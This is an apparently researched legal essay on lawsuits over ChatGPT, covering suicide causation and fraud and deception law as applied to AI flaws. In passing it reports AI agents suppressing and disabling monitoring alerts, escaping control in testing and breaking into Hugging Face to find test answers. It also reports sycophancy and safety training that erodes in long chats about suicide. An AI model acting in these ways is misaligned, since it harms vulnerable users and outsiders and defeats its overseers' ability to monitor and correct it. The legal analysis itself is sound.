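OpenAI first argued that Adam was already at risk, because he had told the chatbot of recurring suicidal thoughts going back several years before he used it. The family's complaint supports this, since it quotes him saying that he had been suicidal since he was about 11. That history makes it harder to show that he would have lived if he hadn't used ChatGPT, but it does not rule out that ChatGPT contributed to his death. California juries normally ask whether a defect was a substantial factor in the harm, and it can be one without being the only factor. The history may strengthen the negligence claim, because a company that knows a user is vulnerable has more reason to take care.

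According to *OpenAI claims teen circumvented safety features before suicide that ChatGPT helped plan*, OpenAI also argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT, breaking its terms of use by getting around its safeguards. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that Adam had engaged with ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act". Edelson's argument is stronger, because makers generally have to design for misuse they can foresee, and a distressed teenager rephrasing a question is easy to foresee.

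The third argument was that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. This is evidence that it did not only encourage him. But a referral may do little good if the conversation then continues on the same subject, and more than 100 referrals over seven months would also show that the model repeatedly gave the response meant for a user at risk.

The messages that each side selected cannot show how the conversations went as a whole. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) says that the family chose portions of the conversations that need more context. OpenAI filed the transcripts under seal, and by 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed.

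### The update came after the death

On 24 April 2025, 13 days after Adam died, OpenAI began releasing the update that made ChatGPT more flattering. So neither the update nor the thumbs-up signal it introduced can have caused his death.

The complaint obscures this point when it quotes OpenAI's admission that the model "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous" to support the claim that OpenAI built GPT-4o to be sycophantic. The original statement, excerpted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), begins the explanation with "in this update", which refers to a version of the model that Adam never used.

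The family's case has to rest on GPT-4o's general design, and separate evidence supports that argument. OpenAI said in May 2025 that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". It had also released five major updates to the model in a year, so Adam probably talked to several versions. The version that OpenAI restored on 28 April was probably the one he was using when he died. If the family is right about the design, the rollback put a defective product back into use.

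OpenAI made a more relevant admission on the day the family sued. In a post quoted by *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*, the company wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. The model might correctly suggest a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but give an answer that breaks its safeguards many messages later. Anthropic found something similar when a reminder to Mythos 5 lost much of its effect within three turns. The weakness OpenAI described matches the kind of use in the complaint, and it does not depend on the April update.

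Investigators could test which design choices made GPT-4o's worst replies likely by resampling those replies, first from the unedited conversations and then with the memory removed, with the earlier messages cut, or with another model. This would not show what Adam would have done after a better reply, because investigators cannot repeat the conversation with him.

### What the courts have decided so far

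In February 2026 a California court coordinated 12 lawsuits against OpenAI under the name *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, or JCCP 5431, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Coordination lets one judge manage similar lawsuits, but each family still has to prove its own case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) breaks down eight of the 12, using the lawyers' motion. Five of those eight concerned the deaths of people aged 16, 17, 23, 26 and 48.

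By 1 December 2026, 33 suits were before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). The article mentions no ruling on what caused any of the deaths. It describes a central dispute over whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI argues, a service. If it is a service, the families could not use strict product liability, which doesn't require them to prove that the company was careless, and would have to rely on negligence and other claims.

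A federal judge has also let a separate case over a murder and suicide go ahead. OpenAI wanted it to wait for the California proceedings, but Judge Richard Seeborg refused, according to the Daily Journal. He reasoned that a failure to warn depends on which risks a company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about harm to others and self-harm. (Nine states have also sued OpenAI over its claims of safety, as Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, describe.)

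The most developed ruling on a chatbot came in a case against another company, Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI. Megan Garcia sued it after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to the company's chatbots, which play fictional characters. The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing that the chatbot was a service that produced protected speech. In May 2025 she let most of the claims proceed, as *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech* reports.

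Conway declined to treat the chatbot's output as speech at that early stage, but left room for the argument to be raised again. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy organisation that represents some of the families, overstates the ruling in taking it to mean that a chatbot's outputs "are not protected speech". Conway treated the app as a product only so far as the claims concerned its design, not the ideas its characters expressed. She also assumed that Garcia's allegations were true, as a judge must when deciding whether to dismiss a case, so she made no finding on whether the chatbot caused the death.

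No jury will now decide that question, because in January 2026 Character Technologies and Google, which Garcia had also sued, agreed to settle her case and several others on undisclosed terms. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) counts the settlement among the signs that chatbot makers have less legal protection than they thought. It may be one, but companies also settle claims they expect to win, especially when a trial would make a child's last messages public.

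### How courts handle drugs and toxins

Courts have long dealt with harms that develop slowly and have several possible causes. A claimant who blames a drug for a heart attack or a solvent for a cancer usually has to prove general causation first, meaning that the substance can cause the disease in people at comparable doses. The best evidence is epidemiology, the study of how disease varies between groups. Researchers might follow people who took the drug and people who did not, or compare the past exposures of sick and healthy people.

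If the claimant succeeds, they must then prove specific causation. A doctor looks at the dose, the timing and the person's other risks, and tries to rule out other causes. A diagnosis of mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, points strongly to asbestos because the disease is rare in people who have not been exposed to it. Lung cancer is harder to trace to asbestos if the person also smoked. Suicide is similarly hard to trace because it has many causes that often act together.

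Mathias Habib died in April 2026, aged 15, after conversations with ChatGPT about philosophy. Tech Justice Law (2026) describes him as healthy, with no history of mental health issues, and says that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause. If so, OpenAI could not point to a prior illness, as it did with Adam Raine. But the absence of a known cause is weaker evidence that ChatGPT caused his death than it seems, since 54% of people who died by suicide in 27 US states had no known mental health condition, according to a 2018 report by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.

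His father's lawsuit describes suicidal conversations in late March and April 2026, after OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. He was therefore almost certainly using a later model, and a defect found only in GPT-4o could not explain those conversations.

Chatbot cases have one advantage over drug cases, because a transcript shows what the model wrote, when, and how the user answered, while a solvent leaves no record of what it did to a particular cell. Courts also accept, without statistical evidence, that words can contribute to a suicide. In 2017 a Massachusetts judge convicted Michelle Carter of involuntary manslaughter for pressing her suicidal boyfriend to kill himself, and the state's highest court upheld the conviction in 2019. Like Adam, her boyfriend had been suicidal before. A jury could reason the same way about a chatbot's messages, and might do so without hearing any estimate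 of relative risk.

OpenAI will probably insist on one anyway, since a transcript cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot.

### Probability of causation

When epidemiologists have measured a risk across a population, there is a simple way to apply it to one person. The relative risk, RR, is the risk among exposed people divided by the risk among similar people who were not exposed. Suppose that 100 people in the unexposed group would suffer some harm. In an exposed group of the same size, 100 × RR people suffer it, and 100 × (RR − 1) of those cases are extra. The chance that a randomly chosen case is one of the extra ones is

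probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR

| Relative risk | Cases among the exposed, per 100 expected | Extra cases | Probability of causation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.3 | 130 | 30 | 30/130 = 23% |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 100/200 = 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 300 | 300/400 = 75% |

The civil standard of "more likely than not" requires the probability to exceed 50%, which by the formula means a relative risk above 2. A US appeals court applied this rule in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, where families blamed the morning-sickness drug Bendectin for birth defects. The court held that their experts had to show that the drug more than doubled the risk. Some courts accept a lower relative risk if there is other evidence about the individual, such as the absence of competing causes.

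The threshold can produce odd results when victims have only statistics to rely on. With a relative risk of 1.3, 30 of every 130 victims would not have been harmed without the product, but all 130 would lose their cases. With a relative risk of 4, every victim would win, including the 100 in every 400 who would have been harmed anyway.

The formula is reliable only if the relative risk compares users with otherwise similar non-users. If depressed people turn to chatbots because they are depressed, users will have a higher suicide rate even if chatbots have no effect on suicide. An average relative risk can also hide large differences between people. Suppose that all users start with the same risk, and a chatbot has no effect on 97% of them but multiplies the risk of the other 3% by 11. The average relative risk is 0.97 × 1 + 0.03 × 11 = 1.3, which implies a probability of causation of 23%.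 For someone in the vulnerable 3%, the correct figure is 10/11, or 91%.

A more serious problem with applying the formula to chatbots is that they may also prevent some deaths. If a chatbot saved 30 of the 100 people who would otherwise have died and caused the deaths of 30 others, there would still be 100 deaths, so the relative risk would be 1. The formula would give zero, although the chatbot had caused 30% of the deaths. The company could fairly cite that result to a regulator deciding whether to ban chatbots, but not in reply to the families of the 30 people whose deaths the chatbot caused.

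A study can also miss deaths that an exposure hastened. If someone dies a few months early but would have died during the study anyway, the total count does not change. The epidemiologists Greenland and Robins showed in *Conceptual Problems in the Definition and Interpretation of Attributable Fractions* (1988) that extra cases can therefore be a much smaller share of the total than cases in which the exposure played a part. So a relative risk below 2 is weak evidence that a product did not cause a particular death.

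### A million conversations a week

OpenAI published the best-known figures on suicidal users in October 2025, in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*. It estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. OpenAI reported 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people.

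This figure does not show that ChatGPT makes anyone suicidal, because there is nothing to compare it with. Suicidal thoughts are common. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. Many of the people OpenAI counted would have had the same thoughts without a chatbot, and some may have gone to ChatGPT because they were having those thoughts. The figure also covers only conversations, and nobody knows how many of these people later harmed themselves.

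The count is also inexact. When a condition is rare, even an accurate detector can be wrong about many of the cases it flags. If 0.1% of users were planning suicide, and software flagged all of them but also 0.1% of everyone else, about half of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI warned that such conversations are hard to detect and measure because they are rare.

The number of lawsuits is no better as a measure of risk. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) puts ChatGPT's weekly users at more than 900 million. At the world average suicide rate of roughly 9 per 100,000 a year, about 81,000 of them would die by suicide annually even if the chatbot had no effect. A few dozen lawsuits could come from a product that is harmless on average, or from one that causes thousands of deaths nobody has connected with it.

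### What studies of users have found

Randomised trials give the clearest evidence of cause, because chance decides who gets which treatment. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), a study by MIT and OpenAI, randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT for four weeks, either by typing or by speaking to one of two voices, and to discuss personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But the participants chose how much to use it, so loneliness may have led to the heavy use. Everyone used ChatGPT, so the trial could not compare using a chatbot with not using one.

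Kirk and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing a model's disposition in *Neural Steering Vectors Reveal Dose and Exposure-Dependent Impacts of Human-AI Relationships*. They adjusted a model's internal activations to make it more or less inclined to seek a relationship with the user. In trials with 3,532 participants, they randomly assigned people to different settings. Over four weeks, people enjoyed the relationship-seeking versions less but showed increasing signs of attachment to them. A month of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. These results are fairly good evidence for one step in the families' argument, that a warm and engaging design can create attachment, but they are not evidence that attachment leads to suicide.

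*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) tested Therabot, a chatbot built for therapy, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders. After four weeks, depressed users' scores on a standard 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 points for those on a waiting list. Clinical researchers designed Therabot and staff monitored its messages, so the result may not carry over to ChatGPT. But it is evidence that chatbots can have benefits to weigh against their harms.

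Surveys cover more people, but it is hard to separate cause from effect in them. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* (Perlis et al., 2026) surveyed 20,847 US adults. About 10% used generative AI every day, and they had roughly 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression than people who did not. If that were a causal relative risk, the probability of causation would be about 23%, well short of the legal threshold. It probably isn't causal, since the survey collected data at a single point in time and depressed people may use AI more. The survey also measured depression rather than deaths, and most people survive depression.

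Notes that clinicians make while treating a patient are better evidence than a lawsuit filed afterwards. *Potentially Harmful Consequences of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Chatbot Use Among Patients With Mental Illness* (Olsen et al., 2026) searched the notes of about 54,000 Danish psychiatric patients for mentions of chatbots and found 38 patients for whom chatbot use seemed to have had harmful consequences, most often by reinforcing delusions. We cannot calculate a rate of harm from this count, because doctors do not routinely ask about chatbots and would miss many users.

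These studies make it plausible that some chatbots worsen some people's mental health, but none measures the relative risk of suicide, which the formula requires.

### Evidence that could settle the general question

Suicide is too rare for an ordinary trial to detect an effect on it. The US rate is about 14 per 100,000 people a year. By a standard calculation, a study with an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the risk would need to follow about 175,000 users and as many comparable non-users for a year. To detect a 30% increase, it would need about 1.4 million people in each group.

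OpenAI has enough users for such a study, and health services hold records of deaths and hospital admissions. With consent or under strict privacy rules, researchers could link people's chatbot use to these records and compare people with similar histories of depression who used chatbots in different ways. They would need to know what the chatbot wrote as well as how long people used it, because three hours of homework help is a different exposure from three hours of conversation about death.

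Even a study of that size would have trouble separating the chatbot's effect from the distress that leads people to use it. Changes made by OpenAI are useful because users do not choose their timing. Researchers could compare self-harm before and after the company introduced a new version, added parental controls or retired GPT-4o, ideally where some users got the change earlier than others. The flattering version of April 2025 was available for only about four days, which is probably too short to detect anything but a very large effect.

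The strongest study would randomly assign users to different safeguards. OpenAI already tests new versions on random groups of users, and could do the same with two approaches that experts consider reasonable, such as different points at which to end a conversation or alert a trusted contact. Researchers would have to measure the outcome outside the chat, for example from hospital records. If they counted suicidal messages instead, a chatbot that people trusted more might look more dangerous only because people told it more.

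## Fraud claims over AI flaws that nobody knowingly hid

The families suing OpenAI have to connect ChatGPT to a particular death, but state attorneys general have chosen claims that depend less on that connection. On 14 October 2026 eight of them sued OpenAI, mainly for saying its products were safe when, the states allege, they were harmful. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, and California sued in November over hacking by OpenAI's experimental agents.

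Many of these allegations sound like fraud, and Florida pleads it. But fraud law punishes lies, and a developer may not know what its model will do, so it can say something false about the model without lying.

### Fraud and honest belief

The wording varies from place to place, but a person who sues for fraud generally has to prove five things:

1. The defendant made a false statement about a fact that mattered.
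2. The defendant had scienter: they knew it was false or were reckless about its truth.
3. They meant the claimant to act on it.
4. The claimant relied on it.
5. That reliance caused a loss.

The classic case on scienter is *Derry v Peek* (1889). The directors of an English tramway company stated in a prospectus that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed the Board of Trade's consent, which the directors assumed was a formality. The Board refused consent for most of the line, the company failed, and a shareholder sued. The House of Lords found for the directors because they had honestly believed what they wrote. Under Lord Herschell's test, a false statement is fraudulent if the speaker makes it knowingly, without believing it, or recklessly, not caring whether it is true, so a speaker who honestly but unreasonably believes the statement does not commit fraud.

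Parliament thought this too lenient for people selling shares, whose customers could not check what they were told. In 1890 it left the law of fraud unchanged but added a separate rule that made directors liable for false statements in a prospectus unless they had reasonable grounds for believing them.

The US Supreme Court took a similar view of fraud in *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). The president of a Chicago brokerage had stolen customers' money for years, helped by his rule that nobody else could open his mail. Investors sued the firm's auditors, arguing that a careful audit would have uncovered the rule. The Court held that carelessness was not enough for liability under the main federal ban on securities fraud, but left open whether recklessness was enough. Appeals courts have since accepted recklessness if it is an extreme departure from ordinary care that creates a danger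 of misleading people, and the defendant knew about that danger or could hardly have missed it.

Courts also treat wilful blindness as knowledge. In *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), a manufacturer copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Supreme Court held that wilful blindness requires a defendant to believe that a fact probably exists and to take deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A developer would meet both conditions if its staff thought a model probably had a particular flaw and cancelled the test that would have found it.

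Claimants in US securities fraud cases must also describe facts that support a strong inference of scienter before they can see the company's files. In *Tellabs v. Makor* (2007), the Supreme Court required that inference to be "at least as compelling as" any innocent explanation. For a flaw in an AI model, an innocent explanation is nearly always available and often correct, because the staff may not have understood what training had produced.

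### Whether the requirement suits AI flaws

The scienter requirement separates lying from honest error. The distinction matters because a finding of fraud can bring punitive damages and, in criminal cases, prison. The requirement rightly spares a developer who tests a model carefully, reports the results accurately and misses a rare disposition in the model. If that developer risked the same punishment as a liar, it would have good reason to publish as little as possible.

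The scienter requirement also protects developers who do not look for flaws. Suppose one company runs 10,000 simulated sessions and records 12 in which its model deletes data without asking, while a competitor runs none. Both then advertise their models as safe. Only the first has created a document that a prosecutor could use, although the second took less care. The rule on wilful blindness probably would not apply to the second company unless someone there already suspected this particular flaw. Everybody in the industry knows that models have flaws of some kind, but that general knowledge would probably not be enough.

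This argument has limits, because developers have other reasons to test. They will lose customers if their model deletes customers' data, and they can be sued for negligence if they are careless. The first company can also protect itself by publishing what it found. The pressures to test are weakest for rare flaws that mainly hurt outsiders, such as a tendency to break into strangers' computers.

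The reliance requirement excludes even more victims than the scienter requirement does. According to KQED, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to their test. The attack did not depend on Hugging Face believing OpenAI's statements about safety, so Hugging Face would have no ordinary fraud claim over it even if every one of those statements had been a deliberate lie.

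### How a company knows something

A company has no mind of its own, so courts look at what its employees knew. In the simplest case, a single employee makes a statement as part of the job while knowing it is false, and the law usually treats that knowledge as the company's. Prosecutors could date GM's knowledge partly from a meeting where senior staff heard about the switch.

Often no single person knows enough. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash 31 times, each time by handing a teller several cheques for smaller amounts. The bank had to report cash transactions above $10,000 but did not report these. The trial judge told the jury to add together what the employees knew, so that if one knew part of the reporting rule and another knew a different part, the bank knew both. The appeals court agreed, reasoning that a company should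 not escape a duty by dividing the work.

Courts have been reluctant to apply the idea of pooled knowledge to fraud. In *Southland v. INSpire* (2004), another appeals court held that judges in securities cases should consider what the people who made or approved the statement knew, not what the staff knew as a whole. In 2010 the appeals court in Washington rejected pooled knowledge in a case about false claims for government money. This reluctance makes sense because the Bank of New England had failed to file a form, which an organisation can do without anyone intending it, whereas a lie requires someone to make a statement they know is untrue. Combining what several innocent people knew doesn't show that any of them did that.

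Under a middle position, a court can infer that somebody senior knew a claim was false without being able to say who. When *Tellabs* returned to the lower court in 2008, Judge Richard Posner gave the example of GM announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. The same reasoning would apply to a developer that claimed to monitor every test and monitored none, but it would not help much with subtler errors. A tester may have seen some odd replies, an engineer may know that a monitoring tool has gaps, and a copywriter who has met neither of them may describe the product as safe. On these facts nobody lied, even though the company as a whole had reason to doubt the copywriter's claim.

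### When the model does the concealing

An AI model can hide things from the company that made it, a possibility GM never faced. According to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026), OpenAI reported in early October that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring. If such an agent concealed a break-in while OpenAI assured customers that its monitoring worked, could a court treat the agent's knowledge as OpenAI's?

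Under present law, information held in an AI model almost certainly could not count as its developer's knowledge. The American Law Institute's restatement of agency law classes a computer program as an instrument of the person using it, not as an agent whose knowledge is attributed to a principal. Even a human employee's knowledge is usually not attributed to the employer if the employee was deceiving the employer for their own ends. A model that conceals a flaw therefore tends to help the developer's defence, because the concealment explains why nobody knew. This changes once the developer discovers the concealment. OpenAI, for example, could not now claim that its agents are unable to disable monitoring and then plead ignorance.

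When a claim about a program's actions depends on someone's state of mind, judges have sometimes examined the programmer's. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), trading software had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price, and Singapore's highest court asked what its programmer had known or believed when writing it. This method suits software that follows fixed rules but works badly for a language model, whose dispositions come from training and may surprise everyone who worked on it.

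Bathaee made a version of this argument in *The Artificial Intelligence Black Box and the Failure of Intent and Causation* (2018). A trading program might learn to mislead other traders even though its owner never wanted that and could not have predicted it, so a court would find that the owner had no intent to mislead. Bathaee proposed a sliding scale, on which courts would relax the intent requirement when a company lets an opaque program act alone, and keep it when people supervise a program they can understand.

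In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue that the law should hold the people who build and use AI to objective standards, such as reasonable care, rather than look for intentions in the program. They also argue that people should not owe less care when they use a program instead of a person.

Both proposals have drawbacks. Selbst pointed out in *Negligence and AI's Human Users* (2020) that reasonable care depends on what one can foresee, and that AI's errors are often hard to foresee, so an objective standard may also leave many harms without liability. A sliding scale requires a judge to decide how opaque a model is, which is difficult because researchers can read its chain of thought but cannot fully trust it. Relaxing the intent requirement would also blur the difference between a liar and a careless developer. Ayres and Balkin's approach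 seems better on this point, because it leaves fraud law as it is and makes more use of other rules.

Diamantis took the opposite view in *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), arguing that a company that delegates its thinking to algorithms should be held responsible for their states as if they were its own. This would close the liability gap that automation creates. But a court would have to determine what a model knew, which Anthropic could not do reliably for Mythos 5 even by questioning it directly.

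### What the states accuse OpenAI of

All but one of the eight states that sued OpenAI in October have Republican attorneys general, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). The exception is Arizona, and the other seven are Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The states filed separately in their own courts but have the same lawyers, and Bernard and Hendrix found long identical passages in the complaints. Florida had already made many of the same points in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), which also names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant.

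The states object to statements of very different kinds:

| Claim or impression | Who objects | Alleged problem |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default" | Florida | Use can lead to self-harm, cognitive decline and addiction |
| Safety comes first, or is core to OpenAI's mission | Florida, West Virginia | OpenAI put growth and new releases ahead of safety |
| Models go through adequate safety tests | Florida | GPT-4o got one week of evaluation when it needed months |
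| ChatGPT is a reliable help with health, business and research | Florida and the eight states | It makes frequent errors, which the advertisements left out |
| A large share of computing power would go to safety research | Florida and the eight states | By Florida's account, OpenAI promised 20% and gave 1–2% |
| The app is suitable from the age of 12 or 13 | The eight states | It exposes children to harm |
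| ChatGPT has human qualities | Florida | It says "I" and uses emotional language to win trust |

The promise about computing power is the easiest to check. Like GM's torque specification, it sets a figure, 20%, which someone with access to OpenAI's records could compare with what the safety team received. It is still a doubtful basis for fraud, because a promise is a lie only if the speaker did not mean to keep it when making it, and few parents can have chosen ChatGPT because of how OpenAI divided its computers. Parents might care about "core to our mission", but the phrase is so vague that a court could dismiss it as puffery, a boast that no sensible buyer takes as fact. The statement about teenagers is the most promising for the states, since it is fairly specific and OpenAI aimed it at families.

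Florida also tries to show that OpenAI knew of the danger by citing its 2023 technical report on GPT-4, which warned that the model might give advice on committing crimes when it received unsafe input. The report is good evidence that OpenAI knew, but it is poor evidence of concealment because OpenAI published it. The warning still may not make up for a reassuring advertisement, since parents do not read technical reports. Florida's evidence on testing is more damaging, if accurate. The state alleges that Altman personally overruled staff who wanted more time to examine GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's preparedness team later described the process as "squeezed". The complaint is less careful when it relies, as the Raine family's does, on OpenAI's admission about an update that came after Adam's death.

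OpenAI's public reply to the October suits was mostly about its safeguards. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to parental controls, break reminders and age-based protections, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). The company also stated that "no system can be perfect". That is true, and it would answer anyone who took "safe" to mean free of all risk, but it does not address the allegation that OpenAI's advertising gave parents too little idea of the imperfections.

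### The statutes and the place of intent

Florida pleads ten counts, four of them under the Florida Deceptive and Unfair Trade Practices Act. One of those four borrows the standards of a federal children's privacy law. The other six are negligence, gross negligence, two forms of strict product liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance (harm to the community at large). The eight states rely mainly on their own consumer-protection laws. Montana also brings privacy claims, and Iowa has a separate count over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix report.

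Fraud is much harder to prove than the other claims. In its fraud count, Florida alleges that OpenAI "has known, or should have known" that ChatGPT was unsafe for teenagers. Under *Derry v Peek*, only "has known" describes fraud, because "should have known" describes carelessness. Florida also has to show that consumers relied on what OpenAI told them and that harm followed.

Under the deceptive practices act, by contrast, a statement or omission breaks the law if it is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to that consumer's detriment. The company's knowledge mainly affects the fine, which can reach $10,000 for each willful violation. A violation can count as willful even if the company didn't know its conduct was deceptive but should have. Common Dreams' *State AGs Sue ChatGPT Maker OpenAI* (2026) quotes the words "willful" and "reckless" in its headline, which a reader could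 easily take for an accusation of lying.

Other states draw the line in different places, so deception law does not always dispense with knowledge:

| Law | What a state must show about knowledge or intent |
| --- | --- |
| Ordinary fraud | Knowledge or recklessness |
| Florida's deceptive practices act | Nothing for a basic violation; "knew or should have known" for civil penalties |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Nothing for a basic violation; wilfulness can raise the penalty, up to $2,500 a violation |
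| Iowa's Consumer Fraud Act | Nothing for an injunction or refunds over a false claim; for an omission, intent that others rely on it |
| Idaho's Consumer Protection Act | That the company knew, or with due care should have known |
| Arkansas's Deceptive Trade Practices Act | Knowledge, for false claims about a product's characteristics, though a broader clause covers other deceptive acts |

### Why deception law needs less proof of cause

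A state suing over an advertisement doesn't have to prove specific causation, as a family suing over a death does, or even identify anyone who died. It has to show what the company claimed, how a reasonable consumer would understand that claim, and why that impression was wrong. Arizona's statute applies whether or not anybody was misled. A state therefore doesn't need the large studies of suicide risk that the families lack.

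To prove that "safe by default" is misleading, Florida still needs some evidence that ChatGPT endangers teenagers, which is close to a question of general causation. But the standard is easier to meet. Records showing that the model often gave dangerous replies to test accounts posing as 14-year-olds would help considerably, even if nobody could say how many real teenagers had acted on such replies. Florida's claims for damages under negligence and product liability do require proof that ChatGPT caused harm, and the state alleges that it did.

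Deception law also gives companies more reason to test. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer regulator, expects a company to have a reasonable basis before it makes a factual claim, and under Florida's act courts must give great weight to the FTC's interpretations. In 2024 the FTC alleged that DoNotPay, which had advertised "the world's first robot lawyer", had never tested whether its chatbot's work matched a human lawyer's. The company settled for $193,000. The FTC did not have to show that anyone at DoNotPay thought the chatbot was bad. Under such a rule, the company that ran 10,000 sessions is in a better position than the one that ran none, provided it reports what it found.

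Altman's description of GPT-5 as a "team of Ph.D. level experts in your pocket" raises a similar question. The comparison with DoNotPay is imperfect because OpenAI had plenty of test results for GPT-5. But it is less clear whether good scores on science exams support a claim about advice on somebody's health.

Penalties can be very large, depending on how a court counts violations. Florida alleges that ChatGPT has millions of users in the state. At up to $10,000 per violation, the maximum would be $10 billion if a court counted one violation for each of a million users, but $500,000 if it counted 50 advertisements. James Uthmeier, Florida's attorney general, spoke of potential penalties in the billions, according to WNYC's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over alleged safety lapses*, a total that would require something like counting by user.

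The families might not receive any of this money. Civil penalties normally go to the state, and refunds of subscription fees would be trivial next to the loss of a child. But the suits could give them a court order making OpenAI change how ChatGPT works, which all eight states are seeking. Some of the states also want limits on self-improving models until someone shows that the models share human values. That demand goes well beyond correcting a misleading advertisement, and a court may doubt that a consumer statute allows it.

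A company can also reduce its exposure to fraud suits by claiming less about its models. That is welcome if the company replaces "safe" with an accurate account of the risks, but not if it stops publishing test results. California has tried to prevent companies from withholding such information about the most dangerous models.

### California's rule on catastrophic risk

SB 53, a California law in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks. It also forbids materially false or misleading statements about those risks or how the developer manages them. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances are exempt.

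The exception requires reasonableness as well as good faith, which brings SB 53 closer to what Parliament did for company prospectuses in 1890. Good faith alone would reproduce the rule in *Derry v Peek* and protect any sincere developer, however little it had checked. Under SB 53, a developer that has run sensible tests and described them fairly has a defence even if it turns out to be wrong, but one that has tested nothing would struggle to show that its confidence was reasonable.

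The rule is narrow, however. A risk counts as catastrophic only if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an autonomous cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The rule doesn't cover a claim that ChatGPT is good for teenagers. Only the attorney general can enforce the rule, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is little for a company of OpenAI's size.

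California's suit of 16 November against OpenAI concerns the kind of danger that SB 53 addresses, but the title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance statute. Claims under the Unfair Competition Law can be based on violations of other statutes, so citing it does not rule out a claim based on SB 53. The state objects to OpenAI's assurances that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight. Attorney General Rob Bonta compared AI to older products, saying that "whether it's a car or a toy" a company must not build or test dangerous things without safeguards (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*).

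The complaint alleges that in the weeks before the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. In a fraud case, the outcome could depend on which it did. Staff may have lied if they saw the signs and kept promising oversight, but they were careless at worst if they missed them. This shows why California chose the Unfair Competition Law, which does not require scienter. The state can win under that law in either case, so long as the promise of oversight was likely to deceive.

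The state's strongest figures concern disclosure. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, but it had publicly disclosed 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The gap alone does not prove deception. Silence is usually lawful unless there is a duty to speak, and presenting 27 incidents as examples would be different from presenting them as a full list. OpenAI may also have identified some of the other incidents only after its public disclosures.

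California complains that OpenAI has obstructed its investigation by answering subpoenas with public material and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with Bonta's office. Pusateri also objected, Boone reports, that the suit singles out one company for a problem that every major AI lab has found. This is a fair complaint about whom to sue, and Anthropic's own break-ins support it, but it is a weaker defence on the merits because labs should mention a problem they all know about when they describe their safeguards.

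Investors can also sue a developer that sells shares to the public. If the document registering the shares contains a material falsehood, buyers can generally recover from the company without proving scienter. The Supreme Court said in *Omnicare* (2015) that even a sincere opinion can mislead if it leaves out facts about its basis, such as that nobody had looked into the matter. Warnings can mislead too. In 2021 an appeals court let investors sue Alphabet, Google's parent company, for presenting a privacy failure as a mere possibility when it allegedly knew that one had already occurred. A developer would invite the same claim if it warned that its models "might" enter outside systems after they had already done so.

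### Four situations compared

How strong a claim is depends on what the developer had learned and what it then said:

| Situation | Fraud claim | Deception claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No test revealed the flaw | Very weak | Weak, unless the company promised safety without qualification |
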